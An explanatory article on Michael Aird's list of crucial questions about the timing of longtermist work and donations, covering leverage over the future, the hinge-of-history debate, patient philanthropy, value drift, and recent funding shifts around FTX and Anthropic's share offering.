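# Michael Aird's Crucial Questions on the Optimal Timing of Work and Donations

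## What the list asks and how its questions fit together

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists work to reduce existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Longtermists with money or working years to contribute must also decide when to use them. A donor can give this year, or invest and give a larger sum later. A young researcher can start on a problem now or spend several years getting better at research first.

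Michael Aird published *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* on 14 August 2020, when he was writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. The post is a structured list of questions that bear on this decision. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Aird mostly did not answer the questions. He wanted the post to serve as an orientation, a research agenda and a reading list, and in much of it he points to earlier arguments and notes what would follow if they were right.

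### Where the list came from

The post is part of a series and expands on the timing topic from *Crucial questions for longtermists*, an overview Aird had published two weeks earlier, on 29 July. The overview also covers AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and totalitarianism, among other topics. In it, Aird complained that thinking about longtermist strategy had grown quickly but was scattered across articles, blogs and podcasts, which often used different terms for similar things. He sorted the questions into topics and broke each one into smaller questions that feed into it.

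Aird chose questions on which longtermists disagree, where the disagreement explains why they do different things. He also included questions that some of them seemed not to have noticed, and left out whatever all longtermists accept. He took longtermism as given and mostly set moral philosophy aside, so the list doesn't help someone wondering whether the far future should count for so much, although Aird thought many of the timing questions would interest such a reader anyway.

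Aird began drafting in March 2020, building partly on ideas from Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, and had the core structure by April. In July, two other forum posts, Michael Dickens's *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* and Sjir Hoeijmakers's *The case for investing to give later*, addressed some of the same questions. Aird added links to both and adopted Hoeijmakers's distinction between exogenous learning (knowledge that arrives whatever the donor does) and endogenous learning (knowledge that the donor's own spending or work produces). Expecting a lot of exogenous learning is a reason to wait, while the prospect of endogenous learning is a reason to start soon.

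### Direct work, punting and leverage

One of the list's three main terms is "direct work", which Aird took from the philosopher William MacAskill. It means spending money or labour now to affect the future, rather than building up resources for later use. Aird found it inconvenient that people also commonly use the phrase to distinguish jobs that do good in themselves from jobs that pay well enough to fund donations. In the list's sense, a donation can be direct work.

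The alternative is to "punt to the future", which means passing resources or ability on to later people or to one's later self. Aird described three options for donors: give to effective charities now, invest in order to give later in life, or put the money in a foundation that will disburse it after their death. He gave workers similar options. They could try to improve the odds that a transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) goes well if it comes in the next decade. They could also acquire the networks and skills to reduce the risks of such a transition decades from now, or build a movement or do abstract strategic research for others to use. Aird first distinguished building one's own skills from punting, but later counted "career capital" as a form of punting, which is the more convenient usage.

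"Leverage over the future" is how much good one extra unit of resources can do at a given time if it must go to direct work at that time. Aird relied on MacAskill's definition, under which one time has more leverage than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to a like-minded altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, provided the recipient spends it on direct work instead of investing it. Without that condition the comparison would be useless for Aird's purpose, because money given earlier could always earn interest, and the comparison would mix the value of direct work at that time with the value of investment returns.

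Leverage also differs from how much happens in a period. In MacAskill's example, the 20th century may have been more important overall than the 17th, but an individual altruist might have had more influence in the 17th century because it had about a fifth as many people. Only present and future leverage matters for the decision, since savings can't be spent in the past.

### The four questions

In condensed form, the list runs as follows.

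- How will leverage over the future change over time?
  - What should one assume before looking at the details of the present?
  - How will knowledge about what to do improve?
  - Will longtermist causes become more or less neglected?
  - Which windows of opportunity will open or close, and when?
  - Are people biased towards thinking their own time unusually important, and how often have they been wrong about it before?
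  - If leverage were higher at some later time, would longtermists notice?
- How effectively can one punt to the future?
  - How fast will financial investments grow over the long term?
  - How often will savers lose their funds to expropriation (seizure, taxation, theft or legal change), and does the danger grow with the size of the fund?
  - How fast do other kinds of punting, such as movement building, "grow"?
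  - Would the people on the receiving end act in ways the giver would endorse?
- Which kinds of direct work have benefits that compound?
- Do returns to direct work within a given period diminish, and how steeply?

The last two questions have no sub-questions. Direct work compounds when it brings in further resources. Research on a specific problem in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) might attract funding and talent to the field, or give later researchers something to build on. Aird noted that such research could also backfire if outsiders judged it premature and stayed away. To illustrate diminishing returns, he imagined a year in which the first $100 million spent on catastrophic biological risks funds the most cost-effective projects, so the next $100 million achieves less.

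### How the answers combine

Aird described what the answer to each question would favour if everything else were equal, and used two invented donors to show that other considerations can outweigh any one answer. Alice believes leverage is rising, so that $1,000 given in ten years would do more good than $1,000 given today. She may still give today because she worries about value drift, a change in her own values that would lead her away from her plan to give later. Bob believes leverage is falling, but he may still wait because he expects ten years of investment returns to outweigh the fall.

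A simple break-even rule shows how both can be reasonable. Aird's post contains no such formula; the rule is a reconstruction from his questions. Waiting beats acting now when

G × S × L > 1

Here G is the factor by which the resources grow during the wait, S is the chance that they survive and that someone uses them well, and L is leverage at the later date divided by leverage now.

If $1,000 is invested for ten years at 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $1,629, so G is 1.629. If nothing can go wrong with the money, S is 1, and waiting is better unless L is below 1/1.629, or about 0.61. That would mean leverage falling by more than about 39% over the decade, or a little under 5% a year. Bob could expect it to fall by a quarter and still do better by waiting, since 1.629 × 0.75 is about 1.22. But if Alice sees only an even chance that she will still want to donate in ten years,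 S is 0.5 and G × S is about 0.81, so leverage would have to rise by more than about 23% for waiting to be better. If she expects a smaller rise, she is right to give now, even though she thinks the future offers better opportunities.

The answer to Aird's question about leverage determines L, and the answer to his question about punting determines G and S. Compounding affects the other side of the inequality, where the 1 represents direct work whose benefits end with the work itself. If a grant made today also builds a field, and this raises the grant's value by half, the 1 becomes 1.5. The same ten years at 5%, with no risk of loss, would then offset a fall in leverage of only about 8%.

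Diminishing returns complicate L. Each further dollar that altruists spend this year does a little less good than the one before, so present leverage falls as present spending rises, and at some point the next dollar would do more good if saved. The rule therefore applies only to the next dollar, not to a whole fortune. The effect of diminishing returns also depends on how neglected longtermist causes will be. Steep diminishing returns strengthen the case for saving if these causes will attract less money in future, because the savings would reach good projects that nobody else was funding. They strengthen the case for spending now if the causes are about to attract many more donors.

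This is one reason Aird objected to framing the problem as "give now vs. later". In any period a person can spend any share of their resources, from none to all. "Later" can also mean anything from a few months to several millennia, and the best strategy does not change smoothly as the time gets further away. Aird suggested that someone who expects leverage to peak in a few decades might do much the same things as someone who thinks the peak has already begun, such as supporting alignment work on current AI systems. Someone who expects the peak a century or more away might set up a foundation, since they will probably not live to see it. But someone who expects it millennia away, with some chance that it is now, might act as though it were now, because influence over thousands of years is too hard to predict, which makes S in the rule almost zero.

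Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because punting may be least likely to work in the worlds where it would be most useful. Aird raised this possibility in a comment under the post, as a sub-question he had left out for length. A looming global catastrophe makes spare resources more valuable, but it can also destroy them, disrupt the rule of law or break up the movement meant to use them. Suppose there are two equally likely futures and, for simplicity, no growth. In the calm one, savings are safe and leverage stays as it is today. In the dangerous one, leverage triples but savings have only a one in five chance of surviving. Average S is 0.6 and average L is 2, which gives 1.2 and seems to favour waiting. Multiplying S by L within each future and then averaging the results gives 0.8, which favours acting now. Aird called his point speculative, and these numbers are only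 an illustration, but anyone who estimates the factors one at a time could make this mistake.

### The blurred line between spending and investing

Aird conceded that one could replace his question about compounding with the question of how much direct work and punting overlap. Four months later Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, argued that the overlap is very large. Donors experience writing a cheque as spending, but Cotton-Barratt wrote that most such cheques are investments from the standpoint of the longtermist community, because they pay for research, career development, books and community building that should bring in more people and money later. If so, the choice between donating and saving is often a choice between two investments, and it depends on how good the available grants are.

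In the discussion below that post, Aird tried to clarify the terms. The economist Philip Trammell had used "patient" for philanthropists with little or no pure time preference, meaning that they barely discount a benefit, if at all, merely because it comes later. Readers, Aird included, had then used "patient philanthropy" for the conclusion that one should save. "Patient longtermism" had come to cover both that conclusion and the separate belief that the present is not a time of unusual leverage. Many people also took "investing" to mean only financial investing. Aird preferred to ask first whether to punt or do direct work soon, and then, for those who punt, whether to do it with money or by other means such as movement building. He said that when writing his own post he had found it "surprisingly hard" even to describe his subject.

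### What Aird himself thought

Aird left his own opinions out of the post and gave them in a comment the same day, labelled as personal and tentative. He thought there was a strong case for punting, and also for direct work chosen mainly for its punting-like benefits, such as field building and the information it yields. The case for direct work chosen for its immediate effects seemed weaker to him. He was quite unsure how to divide resources between the first two.

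Aird had hardly thought about the subject a year earlier, and an interview with Trammell had started to shift his views. He also believed that effective altruists had undervalued the arguments for punting until 2020 and had since roughly corrected this. Dickens replied that this could be true only of what people said. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, was still spending around 3% of its budget a year, and Trammell's work suggested something closer to 0.5%. Aird accepted the distinction and edited his comment, adding that he had no strong sense of what balance people were striking or ought to strike.

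For the following year he planned to give 10% of his income to direct work with punting-like benefits, such as mentoring early-career researchers, and to invest more than that for later giving. He thought value drift was a good objection to the plan, but that a donor-advised fund, an account whose contents must eventually go to charity, might partly address it. He acknowledged that the 10% did not follow strictly from the argument. He gave it partly because he wanted to, and thought it quite possible that he should invest that money too.

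In a November 2020 forum thread, *Where are you donating in 2020 and why*, Aird put the chance that an extra dollar would do more good invested than given immediately at somewhere between 30% and 80%. That range was too wide to settle whether he should give or wait, so he relied on option value. He could still give away money he had saved, and he expected useful new work on the question within a year. He later reported giving about 5% of his 2020 income to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, about 2.5% to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and about 2% to CEEALAR, a residence for people doing altruistic projects. He chose the first two partly because they helped train new researchers, which fits the preference he had stated in August. Aird now leads AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy.

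### What the post asked for next

Aird invited readers to add questions, find better ways to group them, and work out how beliefs about one should affect beliefs about another. He thought each question deserved at least a post, and that some could occupy a whole research community. In the series overview, he also suggested systematically surveying experts about what they believed and how they acted on those beliefs.

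Aird's most specific request was for formal models, ideally ones that let readers enter their own estimates and see the results. Several people have since published models of this kind. The forum's *Timing of philanthropy* index page includes Nuño Sempere's *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (November 2021) and Tristan Cook's work on when to spend money on AGI safety (October 2022).

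## Whether altruists can do more good now or later

In the break-even rule, L measures leverage at some later date relative to leverage today. The longest argument about L is about whether the present is an exceptional moment in history. L also depends on what later altruists will know, whether they could recognize the right time to act, and how much other people will be spending by then.

### The argument from a low prior

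The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity lives "during the hinge of history" and will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) turned this idea into the testable hypothesis that we live at the most influential time ever. He defined influence as leverage over the future, which depends partly on what altruists at the time could know, so even a pivotal time can offer little leverage if nobody alive can tell what to do.

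The hypothesis would be true, or nearly true, if either of two views is correct. On the "time of perils" view, extinction risk is unusually high now and will later fall very low. On the "value lock-in" view, some coming technology, most likely AI far more capable than humans, will let whoever controls it permanently entrench their values.

MacAskill thinks the hypothesis is probably false, mainly because so many other centuries could be the most influential one. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. Its expected lifespan is then at least a million centuries, so the prior probability that the present century is the most influential is one in a million. Later centuries have fewer future people to affect, and if we count only the first tenth of that span, the probability rises to 1 in 100,000.

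Raising the probability that our century is the hinge of history from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and the case for either view rests on informal argument. MacAskill also guessed that at least one past century in a hundred would have looked like the hinge to people living in it, given the birth of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. If so, the fact that our century looks like the hinge raises the probability by a factor of at most 100, to 1 in 1,000. After weighing other considerations, he estimated the probability at between 0.1% and 1%.

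Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* defends the time of perils view, replied under MacAskill's post that its conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and that the prior is wrong. Extinction or lock-in can happen only once, and no century after that can be decisive, so a century should be less likely to be decisive the further ahead it is. If each period carries the same unknown risk of such an event, Laplace's law of succession, a standard rule, puts the chance for the next period at 1/(n + 2) after n periods without one. Ord preferred a variant that gives 1/(2n + 2).

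*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so this century's prior chance is about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. But Ord thought one should count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the prior about 5% or 2.5%. Fairly ordinary evidence could raise that above 10%.

MacAskill agreed that earlier people are more likely to be influential but thought Ord's prior was far too skewed. He pointed out that it gives the chance of a decisive event, which may happen without anyone being able to influence it. Ord's rule also fails for other superlatives, since it would have required the first human to be 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the total population is radically uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones. He conceded a different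 problem, which is that the simplest version of his rule, counted in centuries, implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened already. But he thought MacAskill's prior led to an implausible conclusion, that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century even after one has looked at the evidence.

A revised version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), states the hypothesis in terms of people, as the claim that we are among the very most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. MacAskill suggests reading "the very most influential" as the top million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that we are in the top million is one in a million trillion.

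The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that this assumes humanity survives. Parfit's hinge was a time when survival is in doubt, but anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen therefore required only that the *expected* number of future people be enormous. The prior is then the average of 1/N across possible futures, where N is the number of people, in millions, from the present generation onwards. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N, because short futures dominate the average of 1/N, while long futures dominate the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior.

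That is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure, though still small, because the unit is a million people. The effect is larger when the unit is a century. In the 2019 discussion, William Kiely, whom Mogensen credits with similar points, calculated that a 1% extinction risk per century, over at most 1,000 centuries, gives the present century a prior of about 4.65% of being the most influential one left. MacAskill replied that only long futures matter for deciding what to do. Kiely answered that a future may turn out short because people who could have prevented a catastrophe chose to save their resources instead. Kiely's argument is stronger, since those people had great leverage and wasted it.

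### Whether leverage has been rising

MacAskill's second argument is inductive and does not depend on the choice of prior. An educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass resources on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly, because educated Europeans then typically believed that witches could summon storms, saw slavery as natural, and knew nothing of most existential risks. The same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970, since scientists didn't work out the idea of a nuclear winter until the 1980s. If growing knowledge has increased leverage so far and knowledge keeps growing, the most influential people are probably yet to be born.

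Carl Shulman, who advises longtermist donors, disputed MacAskill's claim about past ignorance in a comment on the 2019 post. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers discussed the possibility of AGI from the field's beginnings, and people worried about engineered plagues in the early 20th century. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for an extra altruist to reduce long-run existential risk, because so few people worked in the relevant fields. MacAskill accepted that the claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", although he doubted that he would have singled out AI in the 1950s.

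Mogensen pointed out that MacAskill's argument covers only how good spending has been, whereas a donor has to compare spending with investing. If the two had always been equally good and had improved together, the historical trend would be just as MacAskill describes, but it would give no reason to save. Mogensen also doubted that MacAskill had clearly distinguished spending from investing. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, while shaping lasting values through religious institutions seems to count as spending. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's complaint that most longtermist grants are really investments.

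Much of this dispute matters little to a donor choosing between this year and 2036. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that only the times to which one can pass resources are relevant. MacAskill accepted this in the 2020 paper, though he argued that we are unlikely to be the most influential people even of the next thousand years. But someone choosing among the next three decades starts with a one in three chance that any given decade is the most influential, and ordinary evidence about AI, funding or politics can easily overturn that.

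### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Hoeijmakers's exogenous learning includes scientific advances, projects that other people try out, and moral progress. It also includes learning that money can't speed up, such as results from an experiment that has to run its course or from studies that have to be done in order. A donor who waits gets all this without spending anything, so it raises L. Endogenous learning adds to the value of acting now, because the sooner the results arrive, the more of the donor's remaining money they can guide.

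*Investing to give*, a report from Founders Pledge, the charity where Hoeijmakers worked, estimates how much more good a donor could do by waiting. In its model, a donor named Mary can give $1 million now or invest it for ten years. The model multiplies financial returns, the persistence of the money and its purpose, and the change in cost-effectiveness, which correspond to G, S and L. Under this model, Mary has a 70% chance of doing more good by investing, and on average does nine times as much good as by giving now. The 90% interval for this ratio runs from 0.1 to nearly 40.

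Financial returns account for most of the 70%. The average of nine comes mainly from exogenous learning, because many surveyed experts saw a real chance that it would make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. For helping people alive today, where researchers have already learned much more, the average was only 2.1 and the odds were even. The experts disagreed, and the model left out grants that build up resources for later, which Founders Pledge thought might do as well as investing or better. The estimate is stronger evidence that learning could matter a great deal than that the true multiple is close to nine.

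A reader of the report asked why donors shouldn't pay for future insights now if those insights are so valuable. The answer depends partly on the size of the donor. Almost everything Mary learns in ten years will come from other people's work. A funder that pays for much of a field can't rely on others in this way, because if it waits, much of the learning won't happen.

MacAskill expects later generations to have a better understanding of what is valuable, and sees this as a reason to pass resources on to them. But this reason does not apply to people who simply want their own values to prevail. A Victorian with that aim would have had reason to act at once, or to leave money in a trust bound to Victorian values.

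### Whether anyone would notice the hinge

Saving lets a fund wait for an exceptional opportunity and then spend heavily, a plan Founders Pledge calls "watch then pounce". This works only if somebody recognises the opportunity, and Lewis doubted in the 2019 discussion that people would ever have good enough evidence to do so. He argued that if the evidence is always weak, the best plan is to save until some appears and then spend disproportionately, accepting that it will often be a false alarm.

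In his example, the prior chance that a given decade is the hinge is one in a million, but current evidence suggests 1% for this one. Perhaps altruists should then drop everything else, provided they don't expect the figure to be that high again for another millennium. MacAskill agreed that this would follow, but found it hard to imagine a realistic case in which this decade had a 1% chance and he could be confident that each of the next 99 had a much lower one. He also thought future people might be justifiably far more confident than anyone is today. He favoured a mixed strategy, with some people aiming for impact now and others for a distant hinge.

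The two positions differ over how rare such a signal is. If this decade has a 1% chance of being the hinge and each of the next 99 has a one in a million chance, this decade is about a hundred times as likely to be the hinge as all the others combined. If each of the others also has a 1% chance, this decade is no more likely than any of them. Lewis's argument therefore works only if there is reason to think that the present signal will fade. One reason could be that a technology is expected soon, since the decades after its arrival would be less likely to contain the hinge.

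Convergence Analysis presented Lewis's argument alongside one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky expected people to stay uncertain about how far off AGI was until very shortly before it arrived, because after each breakthrough they still would not know how many more were needed. Anyone who waited for a clear sign would therefore wait too long.

People have also wrongly thought their own time was ordinary. The writer Gwern gave two examples in a comment on MacAskill's post. Lucretius thought that Rome looked inventive only because the world was young, and Isaac Newton explained the inventions of his day in a similar way. MacAskill replied that such mistakes did not make it more likely that the present is the hinge. He added that if each age is more influential than the last, that is a reason to save.

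### Other people's money

A cause can also lose leverage as it attracts support. Convergence Analysis listed several ways this could happen to longtermist work: its movements could grow, concern for future generations could spread, a smaller catastrophe could serve as a warning, or large funds could start spending what they had accumulated. Shulman gave the example of smallpox eradication, which brought far higher returns than donors can find in today's more crowded field of global health. Similarly, founding the field of AI safety achieved more per person than enlarging it by 1% does later.

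How much this matters depends on how steeply returns diminish within a period. Suppose other people's yearly spending on a cause rises from $100 million to $1 billion over ten years, while a donor's savings grow by 63%, as in the earlier example.

- If returns do not diminish at all, L stays at 1 and waiting does 1.63 times as much good.
- If the value of the next dollar falls with the square root of total spending, L is about 0.32 and waiting does about half as much good.
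- If it falls in proportion to total spending, which is what economists call logarithmic returns, L is 0.1 and waiting does about a sixth as much.

The same steepness makes saving attractive if other donors might disappear. Shulman saw a possible crash in altruistic funding as an important reason to save, because medium-sized donors could insure a field against the loss of a very large donor. If returns are again logarithmic, and other spending has a 90% chance of growing tenfold and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth, the average of L is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.09, and waiting does about 1.8 times as much good as giving now. Nearly all of that good comes from the unlikely crash. But if the crash also destroys nine-tenths of the donor's savings, waiting does only about 0.3 times as much good as giving now.

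### From FTX to the Anthropic flotation

Both parts of that example resemble recent events. In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. Much of that was the fortune that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

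Four years after the collapse, there was the prospect of a much larger sum for charity. The AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) set out what the company, its staff and its founders had set aside or promised for charity. The table gives each amount at the offer price.

| Source of money | Value at $83 a share | When charities might receive it |
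|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned fund holding 5% of the shares | about $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | about $20 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and donor-advised funds need not pay out each year |
| Company match on employees' pledges | about $46 billion | Anthropic pays it in shares, so its value also moves with the price |
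| Pledge by the seven co-founders of 80% of their equity | about $112 billion | The co-founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, and the pledge is not legally binding |

Together these come to about $248 billion, more than five times Todd's figure. Very little of it is available now, and the largest part is money that the founders say they intend to give but can still withhold. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

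The two totals also differ in scope, since Todd counted money meant for effective altruism, while the Anthropic money could go to any cause. The first grants from a separate $50 million commitment went to San Francisco charities, including a food bank and a winter shelter. Pollard quotes an estimate of at least $37 billion a year in extra giving from the leading American AI companies, but that figure also covers all kinds of philanthropy.

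Spending on AI safety is far smaller than any of these sums. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, or roughly $650 million a year, but that also covers global health, animal welfare and effective altruism itself. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that gift as policy spending, not charity. If 1% of the $248 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $250 million a year. A donor who expects at least that much, and who thinks returns diminish steeply, has a reason to give before the money arrives. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that his organisation wanted to spend faster, partly because it expected more funding from others.

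The risk is that the money never comes, or that it all loses value at once. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the co-founders' pledge at nearly $80 billion, based on the latest private share price. The IPO raised that to $112 billion within a month. The other three amounts then lost about $12 billion between the stock's debut and the following Monday, which is more than Coefficient Giving has ever directed.

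Coefficient Giving is also exposed to Anthropic, because its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce funding from AI safety's largest established funder and its most likely new donors at the same time. Savings would help the field most after such a fall, but only if the donor had kept them out of AI shares.

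## How well money, skills and movements carry value forward

Even if leverage stays constant, waiting is worthwhile only if resources grow in the meantime (G in the break-even rule) and somebody eventually uses them well (S). Money is the easiest resource to analyse, and Trammell has made the most detailed case for saving it.

### Why patience might pay

Most people would rather have something good now than later, and they care less about their descendants than about themselves. They save only if the return makes up for this pure time preference, so market returns include compensation for impatience. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell 2018) uses the example of a 7% return. If investors were perfectly patient, that would mean a unit of welfare will cost 7% more next year than now. If impatience accounts for two percentage points, the cost is rising by only 5%. A donor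 who doesn't share that impatience still earns 7%, and so does about 2% more good for each year of waiting, which compounds to 21% more after ten years and 6.6 times as much after a century.

The interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) uses land as an example. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so an owner who sells such a lease in effect pays a tenth of the land's price to own it from year 100 onwards. Buyers would pay these prices if they discounted future rents at an annual rate about 2.3 percentage points above the rent growth they expected.

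One objection is that the world's poorest people are getting richer quickly, so the cost of helping them may be rising faster than 7%. Trammell accepted that this could justify giving now instead of in a few years, but not indefinitely, because a donor can always give to ordinary investors instead. He calculated that after 279 years at a 4.4% return, a fund would be 165,000 times larger, while people in rich countries would be about 250 times richer. Giving them the money would then do more good than giving the original sum to the poorest people today. Trammell did not recommend doing this, but the calculation shows that the advantage of giving now must eventually end, provided extra money still benefits very rich people at least a little.

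In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objected that poor people could invest the money themselves if they received it today. This is a good objection if recipients judge their own long-term interests well. Trammell's argument is somewhat paternalistic because it assumes that recipients, like investors, undervalue their own later welfare and their descendants' welfare.

The argument is weakest on how impatient people are. Trammell told a commenter that if he was wrong, the most likely reason was that people have no pure time preference, and that what looks like impatience is really uncertainty about future payoffs. But he thought that, on balance, the evidence pointed to real impatience. Dickens (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, tried to settle on a figure and could not. Survey estimates of pure time preference range from 0% to 6%,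 depending on how the question is worded. Dickens also estimated investors' total discount rates from returns and growth in 16 countries since 1870. Under one common assumption about risk aversion, these ranged from 0.8% in Japan to 4.2% in Denmark, and under a more cautious one, the median was slightly below zero. The economic model behind these estimates predicts that consumption growth and investment returns are perfectly correlated, but the actual correlation was 0.14.

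Trammell limited his 2018 argument to donors who want to raise welfare at the time they spend. A longtermist trying to prevent a catastrophe must instead consider the cost of reducing existential risk, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how that cost changes over time. Cotton-Barratt tentatively advised longtermists to spend more and save less, whether or not they thought the present was unusually important.

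### When other funders are impatient

A patient funder may do best to spend nothing for now if a less patient one funds the same field. Suppose each has $50 million. The patient funder wants the field to receive 1% of their combined money this year, or $1 million, but the impatient funder is already spending 4% of its own money, or $2 million. That is twice what the patient funder thinks best, so it should save its money for the years after the impatient funder has run down its own.

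Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, found that a patient funder in this position often does best to invest everything until it is rich enough to pay the others to spend more slowly. The smaller the patient funder's share of the money, the larger its relative gain from doing so. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) adds that impatient funders benefit from moving first, since they can spend on what they want now and leave others to fund the later years.

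In the forum discussion *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current...*, Trammell guessed that the wait would be about fifty years for a narrow cause with one other funder of equal size and ordinary impatience. For raising human consumption in general, it might be a thousand years, because the fund would first have to own a large fraction of the world's wealth. He noted that such a fund would probably never own that much, even if trying had the highest expected value.

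Trammell also gave his interviewers a rule of thumb for the patient community as a whole. If returns are logarithmic and the present is a typical time, the best share of assets to spend each year equals the philanthropic discount rate, which here means the combined yearly chance of extinction, value drift and expropriation. The rule is a special case of a model of saving that the economist Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

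yearly share to spend = (δ + (η − 1) × r) / η

Here δ is the discount rate, r is the investment return, and η measures how steeply returns to spending diminish, where η is 1 if returns are logarithmic. If δ is 0.5% and r is 5%, the best share is 0.5% when η is 1, 2% when η is 1.5, and 2.75% when η is 2.

In the interview, the 0.5% that Dickens mentioned to Aird is Trammell's tentative estimate of yearly losses from drift and expropriation. It becomes a spending rate only if returns are logarithmic and one ignores the risk of extinction. Trammell guessed that effective altruists were then spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he considered "a little on the high side".

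### How savings get lost

Dickens put together his own discount rate in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* and called his numbers extremely preliminary guesses. The table leaves out changes in the quality of giving opportunities because those fall under leverage.

| Reason the money stops doing good | Yearly rate | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% | Published estimates, which differ widely |
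| AI makes money worthless, through disaster or abundance | 0.001% to 3% | Surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% | Nationwide seizures in Russia and China, out of 23 major countries since 1900 |
| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% | Trammell's estimate from the interview |
| Value drift in an individual | about 10% | Surveys of effective altruists |

Dickens put the total for an institution at 0.5% to 2.3% a year, although the upper ends of his ranges add up to about 3.7%. For an individual, drift outweighs everything else. Savings that grow at 5% a year for ten years reach 1.63 times their starting value. After accounting for drift, the expected value is 1.55 times the starting value for an institution drifting at 0.5% a year, but only 0.57 times for an individual drifting at 10%. Even at 5% drift, the individual's expected value would be 0.98 times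 the starting value, so drift would cancel the whole return.

These figures assume that doing good costs no more in ten years than it does now. If Trammell is right that costs rise nearly as fast as investments grow, waiting gains only about 2% a year, and any drift above that rate cancels the gain. He accepted this in the interview.

The evidence for the 10% rate is poor. One analysis of community surveys suggested that about 60% of people remained involved after four or five years, which implies a loss of roughly 11% a year. A poll of one person's contacts found that 45% remained after five years, a loss of nearly 15% a year. But people can leave a community and keep donating, and one survey found less drift among the wealthy. It is also doubtful that the same rate holds for decades, since those who remain after ten years are probably the most committed.

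Not every change of values is a loss either. Harris's *Summary: When should an effective altruist donate?* reports MacAskill's argument that people should defer to their future selves when the change comes from careful reflection and discussion. But MacAskill thought that a donor likely to break a promise to give later should give sooner, unless a donor-advised fund can solve the problem. Such a fund stops a donor from spending the money on a house, but not from choosing worse charities.

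Trammell took what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions set up over the past thousand years. He found that those that were meant to last and had fairly clear values kept to those values for about 200 years on average. He excluded family trusts, which had done badly, because they do not resemble a large professional foundation. Medieval religious orders often began with vows of poverty but had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then founded stricter orders, but the money stayed with the old ones.

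It is often hard to tell whether an institution has drifted from what its founder wanted. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, has lasted for more than 400 years and may now have more money than it needs to help them. Trammell did not know whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or saw them as the neediest people of the time. If the founder wanted to help the neediest, the charity has failed to do so despite following its stated purpose.

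Uncertainty about the drift rate makes saving look better than a single best guess would. If the rate is certain to be 5% a year, the expected share of a fund's value that survives fifty years is about 8%. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the expected share is about 50%, nearly all of it from the case with no drift. Trammell used this point to defend very long-term funds. The arithmetic is sound, but his argument depends on a realistic chance of almost no drift for centuries, which his own examples hardly support.

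### Whether expropriation matters

In a passage that Convergence Analysis quoted, Trammell argued that expropriation is a reason against long-term investment only if the risk grows with the size of the fund, because the market compensates investors for the risk they all face. If every investor has a 1% yearly chance of losing everything and demands an expected return of 5%, investments must return about 6.1% in years without a seizure (0.99 × 1.061 ≈ 1.05).

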